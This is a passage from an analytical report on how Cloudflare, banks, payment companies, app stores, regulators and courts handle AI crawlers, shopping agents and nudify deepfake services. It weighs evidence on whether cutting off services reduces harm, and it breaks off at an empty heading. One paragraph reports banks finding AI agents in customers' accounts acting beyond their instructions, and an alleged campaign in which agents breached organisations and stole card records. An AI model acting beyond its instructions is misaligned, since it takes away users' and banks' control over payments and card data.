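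An agent must also be able to open the pages it needs, and more than a fifth of the web sits behind Cloudflare. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it was changing its default "to block AI crawlers unless they pay creators for their content". The company's own review, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), reports that the change applied only to crawlers that collect training data and only to domains new to Cloudflare, whose owners could turn the block off. Cloudflare launched a marketplace called Pay-Per-Crawl at the same time. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* describes a broader tool, announced in 2026, that lets a site charge chosen visitors, human or automated, for access to pages, datasets and software interfaces.

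In July 2026 the company divided AI traffic into three classes, each with its own default. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, set them out:

| Class | What the program does | Announced default for new sites from 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Indexes pages in order to answer later queries | Allow |
| Training | Copies pages to train or fine-tune a model | Block on pages with advertisements |
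| Agent | Visits a page for a person, usually in real time | Block on pages with advertisements |

Search Engine Journal, citing Cloudflare's press release, reported that existing free customers who had never changed their settings would also move to these defaults. Cloudflare reasoned that an owner who puts an advertisement on a page wants a person to see the page. An agent comparing running shoes on a review site could be blocked before it reaches a shop because of a setting the site's owner never looked at.

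A crawler usually announces its name with each request, but any program can copy a name. Cloudflare keeps a directory of known bots and gives some of them "Verified" status, which requires an operator to show that it represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default and lets verified bots visit sites that allow their class. If it discovers a bot violating a site's stated limits on reuse, it revokes the bot's status and access. Lee and Becker consider this a serious deterrent. Cloudflare is also proposing that platforms that run agents for other people attach the real operator's name to each request.

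These measures do not stop a crawler that hides well enough. According to Cloudflare's documentation for a tool that monitors logins and sign-ups, requests from assistants that Cloudflare does not recognise "appear as ordinary traffic". The default block therefore works best against developers who identify their crawlers honestly. Lee and Becker acknowledge that newcomers have an incentive to be evasive, since they compete with search companies that use one crawler for both search and training. They also accept that a system built on identity may not suit people who need to stay anonymous.

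### The exception for Google

Google's Googlebot crawler collects pages for both search and AI. Under Cloudflare's July plan, any site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot and the crawlers for Apple and Microsoft's Bing. Cloudflare dropped this on 15 September, the day it was due to start. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a setting that lets a site refuse training but stay in search results, and an "Accountable" designation for crawlers under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft.

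Cloudflare's new setting relies on robots.txt, a file in which site owners state their wishes to crawlers. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs and that Bing plans to honour the new rule from early 2027. Two months earlier, Weiss and colleagues described Cloudflare's own blocking as "far more effective than voluntary standards like robots.txt". A start-up's separate training crawler is still blocked, while Google can keep collecting the pages on the understanding that it won't train on them.

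Cloudflare had little choice but to drop its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. By Cloudflare's own figures, Google supplies about 88 percent of referral visits to sites. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17 percent of Cloudflare's sites block training but under 1 percent block search. The plan would have removed many sites from Google's results even though their owners wanted only to keep their work out of AI models. Cloudflare serves a fifth of the web and can dictate terms to a small AI developer, but it had to negotiate with Google because sites depend on Google for readers.

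Other developers have responded partly by paying publishers. Cloudflare counts more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023 and says the scarcity it created has improved publishers' bargaining position. The count starts two years before the default block, so it doesn't show how many deals resulted from the block. Developers are still requesting pages, and training's share of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify rose from 22 percent in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026.

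### Fraud control or private licensing?

Banks have plausible reasons to worry about fraud. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks warned in September that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a crime campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. The campaign is a reason to protect card data, but it provides little evidence about whether Muse is safe to shop with. An Axios report is more relevant because it describes banks finding agents inside customers' accounts, some of them acting beyond their instructions. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) notes that the Axios report's most alarming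 claims remained unverified in late October.

Agents that work perfectly could also hurt banks. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warned that customers may open an AI agent instead of their bank's app. Dimon said JPMorgan was building its own tools, and Tearsheet reports that the bank's payments division is working on identity and governance systems for agents. According to Beliūnas, the big banks have already blocked unidentified agents and built their own agents, and are now negotiating to sell access.

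Payment companies are competing to set the standards for purchases made by AI agents. Phil Bruno of ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, told Sataua that the card companies were in a "land grab" for standards that could keep commerce in their systems for decades. Yang reports in *Stripe's AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's early lead in agent payments has worried the card networks. AI developers also want a share of each sale. ChatGPT's Instant Checkout charged merchants 4 percent of each purchase, which the merchants considered too expensive.

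The market is still small. In a survey that ACI commissioned, only 7 percent of British and American fashion shoppers said they would let an AI assistant buy within preset conditions without their approval. Current losses from such purchases are probably small too, so the banks are mostly acting on what they expect to happen, which could be fraud, competition or both.

JPMorgan's card block, taken alone, fits fraud control better. It targets the riskiest way to pay and leaves safer ones open, whereas a bank mainly trying to keep rivals out would have more reason to obstruct those too. The stronger evidence for private licensing is the reported negotiation over paid access. Three kinds of information would help to separate the explanations:

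- Loss rates: how often customers dispute purchases made by agents with card numbers, by agents with tokens, and by people. If agents with card numbers cause no more trouble than people do, the case for blocking them is weak.
- Equal treatment: whether an outside agent that passes a bank's security checks can do everything the bank's own agent can.
- The price of access: whether a bank charges roughly what the checks cost, or takes a share of each sale.

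According to Beliūnas, Wells Fargo planned to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from 24 November. This should move much of the loss from the bank to the customer. If the bank continues to block agents after that, direct fraud losses will explain less of its policy, though it would still have to deal with angry customers.

Cloudflare openly presents its policy on AI training as a way to give publishers bargaining power, and preventing fraud explains little of it. But nearly 80 percent of leading AI companies are also Cloudflare customers, and its developer platform runs automated programs for thousands of operators. To check whether Cloudflare favors agents hosted on its own platform, one could compare them with similar agents hosted by its competitors on how many obtain Verified status, how long it takes, and how often they lose it.

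## How governments, courts and campaigns push intermediaries to act

JPMorgan and Cloudflare set their terms for AI agents and crawlers on their own initiative, but intermediaries have more often acted on sexual deepfakes after outside pressure. That pressure ranges from reporters' questions to court orders, though officials have so far aimed the strongest measures mostly at the operators of nudify services rather than their suppliers.

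### Press inquiries and campaigns

Reporters can't force a supplier to drop a customer, but they can put pressure on it by publicizing the relationship. OctoML ended its contract with Civitai within days of 404 Media's investigation in December 2023, although its executives already knew what some of Civitai's images showed.

Press reports also reach officials. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies that they were glad some payment platforms had acted against deepfake sellers, and cited three news investigations as evidence (State Attorneys General, 2025). One was 404 Media's report that Civitai had lost its card processor. The attorneys general had no known part in the processor's decision, but endorsed it three months later.

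Campaign groups can keep pressing companies after news coverage fades. The Tech Transparency Project's January 2026 audit led Apple and Google to remove dozens of apps, but UltraViolet (2026), a women's advocacy group, reports that Google later reinstated many of the 31 it had removed. UltraViolet doesn't say how many returned or whether the developers had fixed their apps first, so the reinstatements may reflect either better filters or a lenient second review.

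On 19 May 2026, UltraViolet and other civil society groups (54 according to the letter, 55 according to EPIC, a signatory) wrote to the National Association of Attorneys General to ask for legal action against Apple and Google, saying there was "no more space for letters and meetings". The groups accused the companies of carrying nudify apps, taking a share of the revenue and leading users to the apps through advertisements and search suggestions. They also raised a national security concern, because some developers were Chinese and China's government could demand the photos that users upload.

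The coalition made a stronger case against the app stores than against the payment companies. It said payment processors had ignored the attorneys general's 2025 requests, but all its detailed evidence concerned Apple and Google. It also accused the companies of ignoring the Take It Down Act on the day the Act's duties for platforms took effect.

The coalition may have helped clear nudify apps from the stores' search results by June, but the Tech Transparency Project's second audit had already given the stores a list of search terms to fix. The association that received the letter can't sue on the states' behalf, so each attorney general would have to decide whether to bring a case.

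### Forty-seven attorneys general write to payment companies

Attorneys general of both parties, from 44 states and three territories, signed the letter of 22 August 2025 to the chief lawyers of the six payment companies. Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Kansas, Montana and Texas did not join. Google also received a companion letter about its search engine, as did Microsoft and Yahoo, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025).

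The attorneys general asked each payment company to describe how it identifies sellers of deepfake NCII tools and content and removes their ability to take payments, "if at all", and to commit to doing more. In the body of the letter they went further, writing that the companies should actively look for such sellers instead of waiting for notice. They pointed out that some sellers displayed the companies' logos on their pages.

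The letter cites no statute the companies might have broken, and it opens by professing "the utmost respect for the First Amendment", which limits how far officials may press a company to suppress speech. Its signatories described it to their own states in very different ways. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* presents it as a respectful request for information. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) told the same companies to stop helping predators profit "or face potential legal consequences". A company's lawyer who read both announcements would probably prepare for legal action.

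Five of the six companies did not immediately respond when Payments Dive asked them about the letter, but they may have replied to the attorneys general privately, as companies usually do. Whether nudify sites could still take payments is a better test. In March 2026, seven months after the letter, ISD's automated survey of 181 such sites detected PayPal on 20, Visa branding on 19 and Mastercard branding on 14. It also detected Stripe on 25 and Square on 39, but the attorneys general had not written to either company.

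These counts don't show that the companies ignored the letter. ISD did not check whether the sites with card logos could accept cards, and it found no evidence that the mainstream payment companies knew what their services were being used for. But the attorneys general had asked the companies to search for such sellers, and an outside research group found possible ones by scanning the sites' pages, which a payment company could also do.

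In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote directly to xAI about Grok. According to the DC Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they urged the company to honour requests to remove images, four months before federal law would require it. Officials can use such letters to press a company to comply with a law before its requirements take effect.

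### San Francisco turns from operators to app stores

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, began by suing the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. He had extended the effort to 22 services by February 2026, when Mantzarlis interviewed him for Indicator (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Even if Chiu won every case, the 22 would be a small fraction of the 181 sites that ISD found a month later. He told Indicator that he wanted others to act too.

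In mid-July 2026, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google about 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's. Most were advertised as face-swapping tools, but his investigators found that they could put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude. TechSpot reports that he threatened penalties of at least $25,000 per violation and accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfake pornography. The companies had 28 days to remove the apps and cut ties with the developers, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026).

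The cost of losing such a case would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. At the minimum penalty of $25,000 per violation, counting each of Apple's eight apps as one violation would cost it $200,000, which is negligible for a company of its size. Counting each purchase instead would bring the penalty for a thousand purchases to $25 million.

Malwarebytes, a security company, notes that Chiu based his argument on payments rather than content moderation. This was probably deliberate, because Section 230 gives a company a strong defence against lawsuits over material that others have posted, but a weaker one against claims that it collected money for an illegal sale. An argument based on payments could also extend to a card processor that has never seen the app.

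Chiu also wrote that the companies had been on notice about such payments for almost a year, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Both had received the attorneys general's letter eleven months earlier. It could not force them to act, but it made it harder for them to say later that they hadn't known.

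Apple responded that it already banned such apps, had removed three of the eight, and was closing their developers' accounts. Chiu's letter was a demand from a possible plaintiff, and Apple was free to dispute it over the other five apps. 9to5Mac's headline, *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, makes the letter sound like a court order.

In September Chiu applied the same approach to advertising. In a letter to Meta about advertisements involving AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Chiu (2026) cited a federal statute that requires companies like Meta to report apparent child exploitation offences to a national clearinghouse once they know about them. The statute doesn't require companies to search for the material.

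### The lawsuit against Visa

No AI case has yet tested how far a card network can be liable to the victims of a merchant's business. The closest precedent is a lawsuit that Serena Fleites filed in 2021 against Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. Her former boyfriend had uploaded sexual videos of her from her early teens. Another 33 plaintiffs have joined her, and Visa is also a defendant in 14 related cases.

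The case affected Visa's conduct long before any trial. In 2022, a judge made a pre-trial ruling against Visa without finding it liable for anything, and Visa then suspended payments to TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising arm. Visa's chief executive disagreed with the ruling but wrote that it had "created new uncertainty" and that the suspension was "based on the court's decision" (The Washington Times, 2022).

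The plaintiffs' main federal claim relies on the Trafficking Victims Protection Reauthorization Act, which lets victims sue people who take part in trafficking or conspire in it. In 2025 Judge Wesley Hsu dismissed the claims against Visa but let the plaintiffs amend some of them. Buchalter's *Fleites v. MindGeek S.A.R.L. & Visa Inc* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out what he required for conspiracy:

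- Visa actually knew of the illegal objective.
- Visa agreed to join the venture.
- Visa intended to further its unlawful purpose.

Hsu accepted that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Visa knew of serious misconduct on MindGeek's sites, but found that they had not alleged an agreement or a shared purpose. Visa had supplied a routine service, and MindGeek's dependence on it did not make Visa a conspirator.

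The plaintiffs then added allegations about special treatment. According to Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*, they claim that Visa and its member banks suggested changes to words and descriptions connected with illegal content, and lifted payment restrictions despite clear signs of trafficking. They also allege an agreement to make the illegal conduct less visible. On 9 July 2026, Hsu ruled that these allegations were enough. If they are true, he wrote, Visa "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny". He also found that the alleged agreement "sufficiently demonstrates conspiracy", as quoted in McGrady's *Court* (2026), a report for the adult-industry publication AVN.

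The trafficking-conspiracy claim and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law can now proceed. Hsu permanently dismissed a separate civil-conspiracy claim, apparently under state law. The case is at an early stage. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal claim. Payments Dive reports that Hsu also refused Visa's request to punish the plaintiffs' lawyers over allegations Visa called baseless, and that both sides asked for a deadline of 8 September for Visa's formal response.

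Hsu has let other companies out of the case. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting CB Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) dismissed the claims against Colbeck Capital Management and related companies, which were among MindGeek's lenders. Riverfront Times reports that he also dismissed a second group of lenders because the plaintiffs had not connected them closely enough to the illegal conduct.

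If other courts follow Hsu, a processor that serves an AI image site will not become a conspirator merely by continuing to process its payments while knowing that some users misuse the site. The processor risks liability if it gives the site special help. Suppose its risk team tells the site to delete "teen" from its list of suggested prompts. This advice reduces the abuse if the site also blocks the images, but if the site only deletes the word, the abuse becomes harder to find, which is close to what the plaintiffs say Visa did.

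A cautious processor could avoid that risk by closing the account without giving any advice. That would hurt sites like Civitai, which already struggled to find out what payment companies wanted. Riverfront Times expects the burden to fall on small adult creators, who are expensive to check and easy to drop. Visa's reaction to the 2022 ruling makes that fear reasonable.

The ruling may also be of little direct use in cases about generated images. The trafficking statute concerns the exploitation of real people through sex or labour, and Fleites appeared in real videos. The target of a nudify service has suffered a different wrong, and her lawyers would first have to persuade a court that the statute covers it.

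### Nuvei and the duty to investigate

On 4 September 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a $4.85 million settlement with Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor. According to the FTC, Nuvei processed more than $30 million between 2017 and 2023 for Reimage, a company that tricked people into paying for computer repairs. Nuvei's own underwriters, who assess new merchants, had called Reimage "very bad". The FTC alleged that Nuvei helped Reimage avoid detection by banks and card networks, and kept the account because it was profitable.

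The legal theory is unfairness under section 5 of the FTC Act. A business practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. Processing payments for a fraudulent merchant easily meets the conditions on injury and avoidability, even when the processor has been careful, so the remaining question is how to weigh the benefits.

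*Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026) argues that a payment processor acting in good faith benefits everyone by giving small and risky businesses access to customers. It therefore concludes that, to hold a processor liable, the FTC must prove that the processor knew, should have known or deliberately avoided knowing that a merchant's transactions involved unlawful conduct. Without this requirement, it argues, processors would have to turn away legitimate merchants. The FTC had never formally taken this position before.

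The requirement protects processors less than it might seem to. Ferguson and Meador wrote that the FTC will assume a processor knows whatever it would have discovered by following the anti-fraud practices that card networks require. Visa's and Mastercard's private rules therefore help define what federal law requires of processors. A processor that ignores a network's tightened rules on checking merchants risks both a fine passed down from the network and a federal complaint.

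The FTC's settlement with Nuvei gives processors that serve AI platforms reason to keep good records of their checks and act on them. Nuvei's written policies already prohibited merchants with unclear owners or a history of fraud, and the FTC used those policies against it. A processor whose policies ban nudify services would be in a similar position if it signed up one called "Undress". The settlement also bars Nuvei from serving merchants on Mastercard's high-risk list, so a private warning list is legally binding on Nuvei.

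The comparison has limits, because Reimage's victims were its paying customers. A nudify site may give its customers what they paid for while injuring a woman who has never visited it. To act against the site's payment processor, the FTC would have to argue that she is an injured consumer too, or rely on the statement's broader reference to "otherwise unlawful conduct". It would have an easier case against the processor of an AI service that cheats its own subscribers. No court has endorsed the theory in a contested case, since Nuvei settled.

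Paddle, another processor that had served Reimage, settled with the FTC for $5 million in June 2025. Civitai had once announced that Paddle would handle its card payments. The investigation illustrates the legal worries payment companies had at the time, though nothing connects it to Civitai's loss of its processor a month before the settlement.

### Statutes that reach suppliers

Legislatures have begun to write duties for intermediaries into law, though they differ over which companies to include and when the duty begins.

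| Law | Who has the duty | When it applies | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 621 (2025) | Anyone whose service keeps a deepfake-pornography service running | After receiving sufficient evidence about the customer | Stop within 30 days, or a court will presume the supplier broke the law |
| Australia's online safety codes and standards | App stores and model repositories, among others | Continuously | Have rules against the worst illegal material and enforce them |
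| EU AI Act, as amended in 2026 | Companies that supply or use AI systems | From 2 December 2026 | No nudify systems on the market |
| US Take It Down Act (2025) | Platforms for users' posts | After a victim's request | Remove the image within 48 hours |
| UK Online Safety Act (2023) | Payment, advertising and search companies; internet providers and app stores | After a court order | Withdraw service or block access |

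California's law comes closest to making the supplier's role unlawful in itself. It covers people who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid non-consensual deepfake pornography. Because it defines suppliers by what they do, it can apply to a host or a content delivery network as well as a processor. The 30-day rule spares prosecutors from having to prove what a large company knew. Once they send it good evidence, the company has to act or explain itself. Chiu's 28-day deadline for Apple and Google would have expired just within that period.

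The law is harder to apply to a general-purpose product. Apple could argue that a face-swap app used mostly for jokes is not a deepfake-pornography service, even if it fails the city's tests. A supplier also gains little by contesting weak evidence against a small customer, so some lawful services may lose their accounts because of a mistaken complaint.

Australia's regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has used its rules to get Hugging Face, a model repository, to change its terms. The country's standard for websites and similar services, in force since December 2024, has a category for platforms that distribute AI models. Hugging Face changed its terms in November 2025 after eSafety raised concerns about how Australians were misusing some of the models on the site. People who upload models must now take steps to reduce the risk that others use them to make child sexual abuse or pro-terrorist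 material. Hugging Face has to enforce those terms and could face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

The change applies to Hugging Face users worldwide because they share the same terms. But the Australian standard concerns child abuse, terrorism and similarly extreme material, so it doesn't directly address a LoRA of an adult actress. A separate industry code requires app stores to hold developers to Australian content rules and to handle complaints about apps.

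The amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 ban companies from putting an AI system on the European market to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or from supplying one without reasonable safeguards against such use. The ban itself places no duty on payment processors or hosts. But national authorities that enforce EU product rules can order an online service to restrict access to an offending product when milder measures fail, which gives them an indirect way to reach app stores and hosts.

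The Take It Down Act hardly reaches the suppliers. Its 48-hour removal duty applies to websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. A card network or acquirer does neither. An app store could conceivably count as a forum, but a nudify app's listing usually contains no intimate image of an identifiable person, so a victim would have nothing to report.

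Model repositories such as Civitai and Hugging Face publish what their users upload, so they are probably covered platforms under the Act. A woman could require Civitai to remove an explicit sample picture of her from a model's page. But the Act applies to intimate images, not to a LoRA that can produce them, so she would have no clear right under it to have the model removed, even though the model could generate thousands more such images.

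### Court orders

A court order is the strongest means of pressure because a company that disobeys it can be punished for contempt. The best-documented order in an AI case bound a website operator, Briver LLC. In June 2025, Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and to a permanent injunction against running any website that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Briver had allegedly run two of the ten sites that the city counted as closed. The injunction required nothing of the companies that had hosted those two sites or handled their payments.

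In Britain, if a website breaks its duties under the Online Safety Act, the regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court for a service restriction order. The order can require a company that supplies payments, advertising or search results to stop dealing with the site. If that would not prevent significant harm, Ofcom can ask for an access restriction order, which can require internet providers to block the site or app stores to remove its app. The court can make either order against a company that has done nothing wrong.

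Ofcom has plenty of grounds to act against nudify sites. Since July 2025, sites that carry pornography have had to verify that British users are adults. ISD found that 163 of the 181 nudify sites it studied appeared accessible from the United Kingdom in April 2026, and only two verified ages. Another 61 just asked visitors to click a button saying they were over 18. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to have age checks on its nudify site Undress.cc.

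The British procedure protects suppliers more than a prosecutor's letter does, because a judge considers the evidence before suppliers have to act. It is also slow, because Ofcom has to investigate the operator, establish a breach and persuade a court. Meanwhile, the operator can open a new domain. ISD considers limited oversight of app stores and payment systems one reason current responses fall short.

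### DeepSeek and China's registration rules

Governments turn to app stores over data protection as well as sexual images. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to Apple and Google as illegal content. Kamp had concluded that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without the protection European law requires. In May she had asked the company to comply, stop the transfers or withdraw the app from German stores, and it had done none of these.

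Kamp used a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act that lets anyone notify a host of illegal material. The host has to consider the notice promptly and give its decision, and it risks liability if it knowingly leaves illegal material up. Kamp could have tried to fine DeepSeek, but the company has no European office, so collecting the money would have been difficult. Apple and Google do have European offices, so she left them to decide a disputed question of privacy law about another company's product.

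South Korea's privacy regulator got a quicker result by dealing with the developer. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 on the regulator's recommendation, and the app returned to the stores in April after the company changed its privacy practices. People who had already installed the app could keep using it during the suspension.

China relies on intermediaries before an app reaches the public. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. A separate notice from the industry ministry that year requires every mobile app operating in China to register. It forbids app stores from distributing unregistered apps, network providers from connecting them and phone makers from preinstalling them.

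Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store about two weeks before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, telling developers that the apps included content illegal in China. A developer without the right registration can't lawfully offer its app in the store, whatever the app does with users' data. Chinese officials therefore don't need to find each foreign chatbot and complain about it, as Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, did with DeepSeek.

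## Whether cutting off services reduces the harm

Officials and campaigners press intermediaries because they expect a service to do less harm once its suppliers have left. That expectation combines four outcomes, and any of them can occur without the others:

- Compliance: the target changes what it does, or closes.
- Lost revenue: the target earns less.
- Displacement: users, files or customers move to another site or another way of paying.
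- Less harm in total: across all sites, people suffer less abuse.

Civitai met many of its processor's demands in 2025 but still lost the ability to take card payments, and the number of people buying its currency then fell by about half. These facts don't show whether people made fewer sexual deepfakes.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that nudify sites produce 100,000 images a month, 60,000 of them on one large site. A payment processor drops that site, and the site's output falls by 80 percent, to 12,000. Its former customers make 32,000 of the missing 48,000 images on other sites instead. Meanwhile the technology gets cheaper, and new users make another 20,000 images on those other sites.

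| Images a month | Before | After, with displacement only | After, with displacement and growth | Same growth, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large site | 60,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Other sites | 40,000 | 72,000 | 92,000 | 60,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 84,000 | 104,000 | 120,000 |

The cut-off prevented 16,000 images a month, because the total was 104,000 and would have been 120,000 without it. Anyone who compared only the totals before and after would conclude that the cut-off had failed, because the total rose by 4,000 even though the number at the large site fell by 48,000.

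That conclusion depends on the figures in the last column, which nobody can observe. If the new users came because they learned of such sites from news coverage of the cut-off, the total would have stayed at 100,000 without the cut-off, and the cut-off made matters worse.

Counting images also treats them all as equally harmful, although one picture that circulates around a school can do more damage than many that their maker keeps private.

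### Why the traffic totals can't be compared

One way to measure total activity would be to add up the traffic to nudify sites each year. ISD has published several such figures and, in its 2026 report, also cites one from Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

| Count | Sites | Traffic | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023, cited by ISD | 34 | Over 24 million | Unique visitors in one month |
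| ISD, May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million | Visits in one month |
| ISD, December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | Unique visitors, monthly average |
| ISD, December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten largest | 161 million | Visits over three months |

The first three figures use different units, so they can't be read as a series in which traffic dipped by 2025 and then almost doubled. A person who returns to a site five times in a month counts as one unique visitor but five visits. This is how ISD's ten largest sites could average about 54 million visits a month when all 181 sites together had 40 million unique visitors. That sum also overcounts people, because someone who tries three sites is counted three times.

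The lists of sites differ as well. ISD's 2026 list includes face-swap tools, clothes changers and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* counts only services that advertise synthetic NCII or that Graphika has high confidence offer it. Average traffic per site fell from about 700,000 unique visitors in the 2023 count to 220,000 in the 2026 count, but this would also happen if ISD had searched harder and found more small sites. The download totals in the two app-store audits have the same weakness.

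Closures are also hard to interpret because a site can shut down and reopen under a new name. Someone checking an old list of sites would count this as a success, while someone compiling a new list would count it as growth. To measure the effect of a cut-off, an auditor would have to follow the same operators over time, including their new domains, and use the same unit of measurement throughout.

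### Three forums after MrDeepFakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, avoided most of these problems by comparing different kinds of pornography on the same forum. They wanted to know what happened elsewhere after MrDeepFakes shut down in May 2025, and they collected 48 weeks of posts, from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025, from three forums:

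- Website A, a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes and deepfakes. The researchers withheld its name to avoid sending it visitors.
- Website B, also unnamed, where users post sexual pictures and choose the category themselves. "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities" are three of the categories.
- The "Adult Requests" board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86.1 percent asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

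They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how many deepfake posts the forum would have had if the event had not happened. They took the forum's other pornographic categories, which the event should not have affected much, and found a weighted average of them that closely tracked the deepfake category beforehand. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The same weights, applied to the other categories after the event, give the expected number of deepfake posts.

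Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two categories with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 had tracked the deepfake section well. If they get 1,000 and 2,000 posts in a later week, the expected number of deepfake posts is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 2,000 = 1,300. If the section actually gets 1,500, the estimated effect is 200 extra posts.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other categories, as if the event had targeted that category. For every category, they divided the squared prediction error after the event by the squared prediction error before it. When the deepfake section has the largest of the 27 ratios, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.037.

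| Forum and category | What they counted each week | Average gap from expected level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
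| Website B, Fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, Celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Activity was at or above the expected level in every category except "Celebrities" on Website B, where the shortfall could easily be chance. Users may also have avoided that label while posting the same pictures. The 4chan result is less certain than its size suggests. Only ten boards were suitable for the test, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so some of the later rise may be users catching up, though the comparison boards had the same outage.

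These results can't show the effect of MrDeepFakes' closure alone, because the site closed on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore had to treat the two events as a single "compound intervention". The closure might have sent users to other forums while the prospect of prosecution kept some of them from posting, or one of the events might have made no difference.

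Website A is even harder to interpret, because posts in its deepfake section began to exceed the expected level in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was about the same, at 763 posts a week. They suggest that users anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

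Better software could also explain the increase in deepfake posts. Synthetic control corrects for anything that affects a whole forum, such as a busy summer, but not for something that affects only AI images. An improved image or video generator would increase deepfake posts without affecting the other categories. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) attributes two thirds of the AI-generated videos on the same 4chan board in early 2026 to one open-weight model, which suggests that a single release can have a large effect.

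The increase is also so large that displacement from MrDeepFakes is unlikely to explain most of it. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over roughly seven years, or about 134 a week, and the rise on Website A alone was more than five times that. MrDeepFakes was probably busier than average in its last months, but its users would still have had to post far more after moving than before to account for the difference. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro emphasise displacement, but they also report clear net growth, which seems to me to account for more of the increase.

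If so, the forums would have grown even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open. The closure may still have done some good, because it took a large and popular video library offline, and the study measured posting, so it would not have detected a drop in viewing. The study is also weak evidence about the Take It Down Act in full operation, because platforms had no duty to remove images until May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. The researchers found no evidence that the three forums were taking material down.

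Earlier closures give some reason to doubt that cutting off services reduces harm. MrDeepFakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018. That same year, two large sites for sex advertisements closed shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, who found that advertisements and visits at offshore sites increased within months and that the closures had no apparent effect on violence against women.

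### 4chan and Reddit after Civitai's ban

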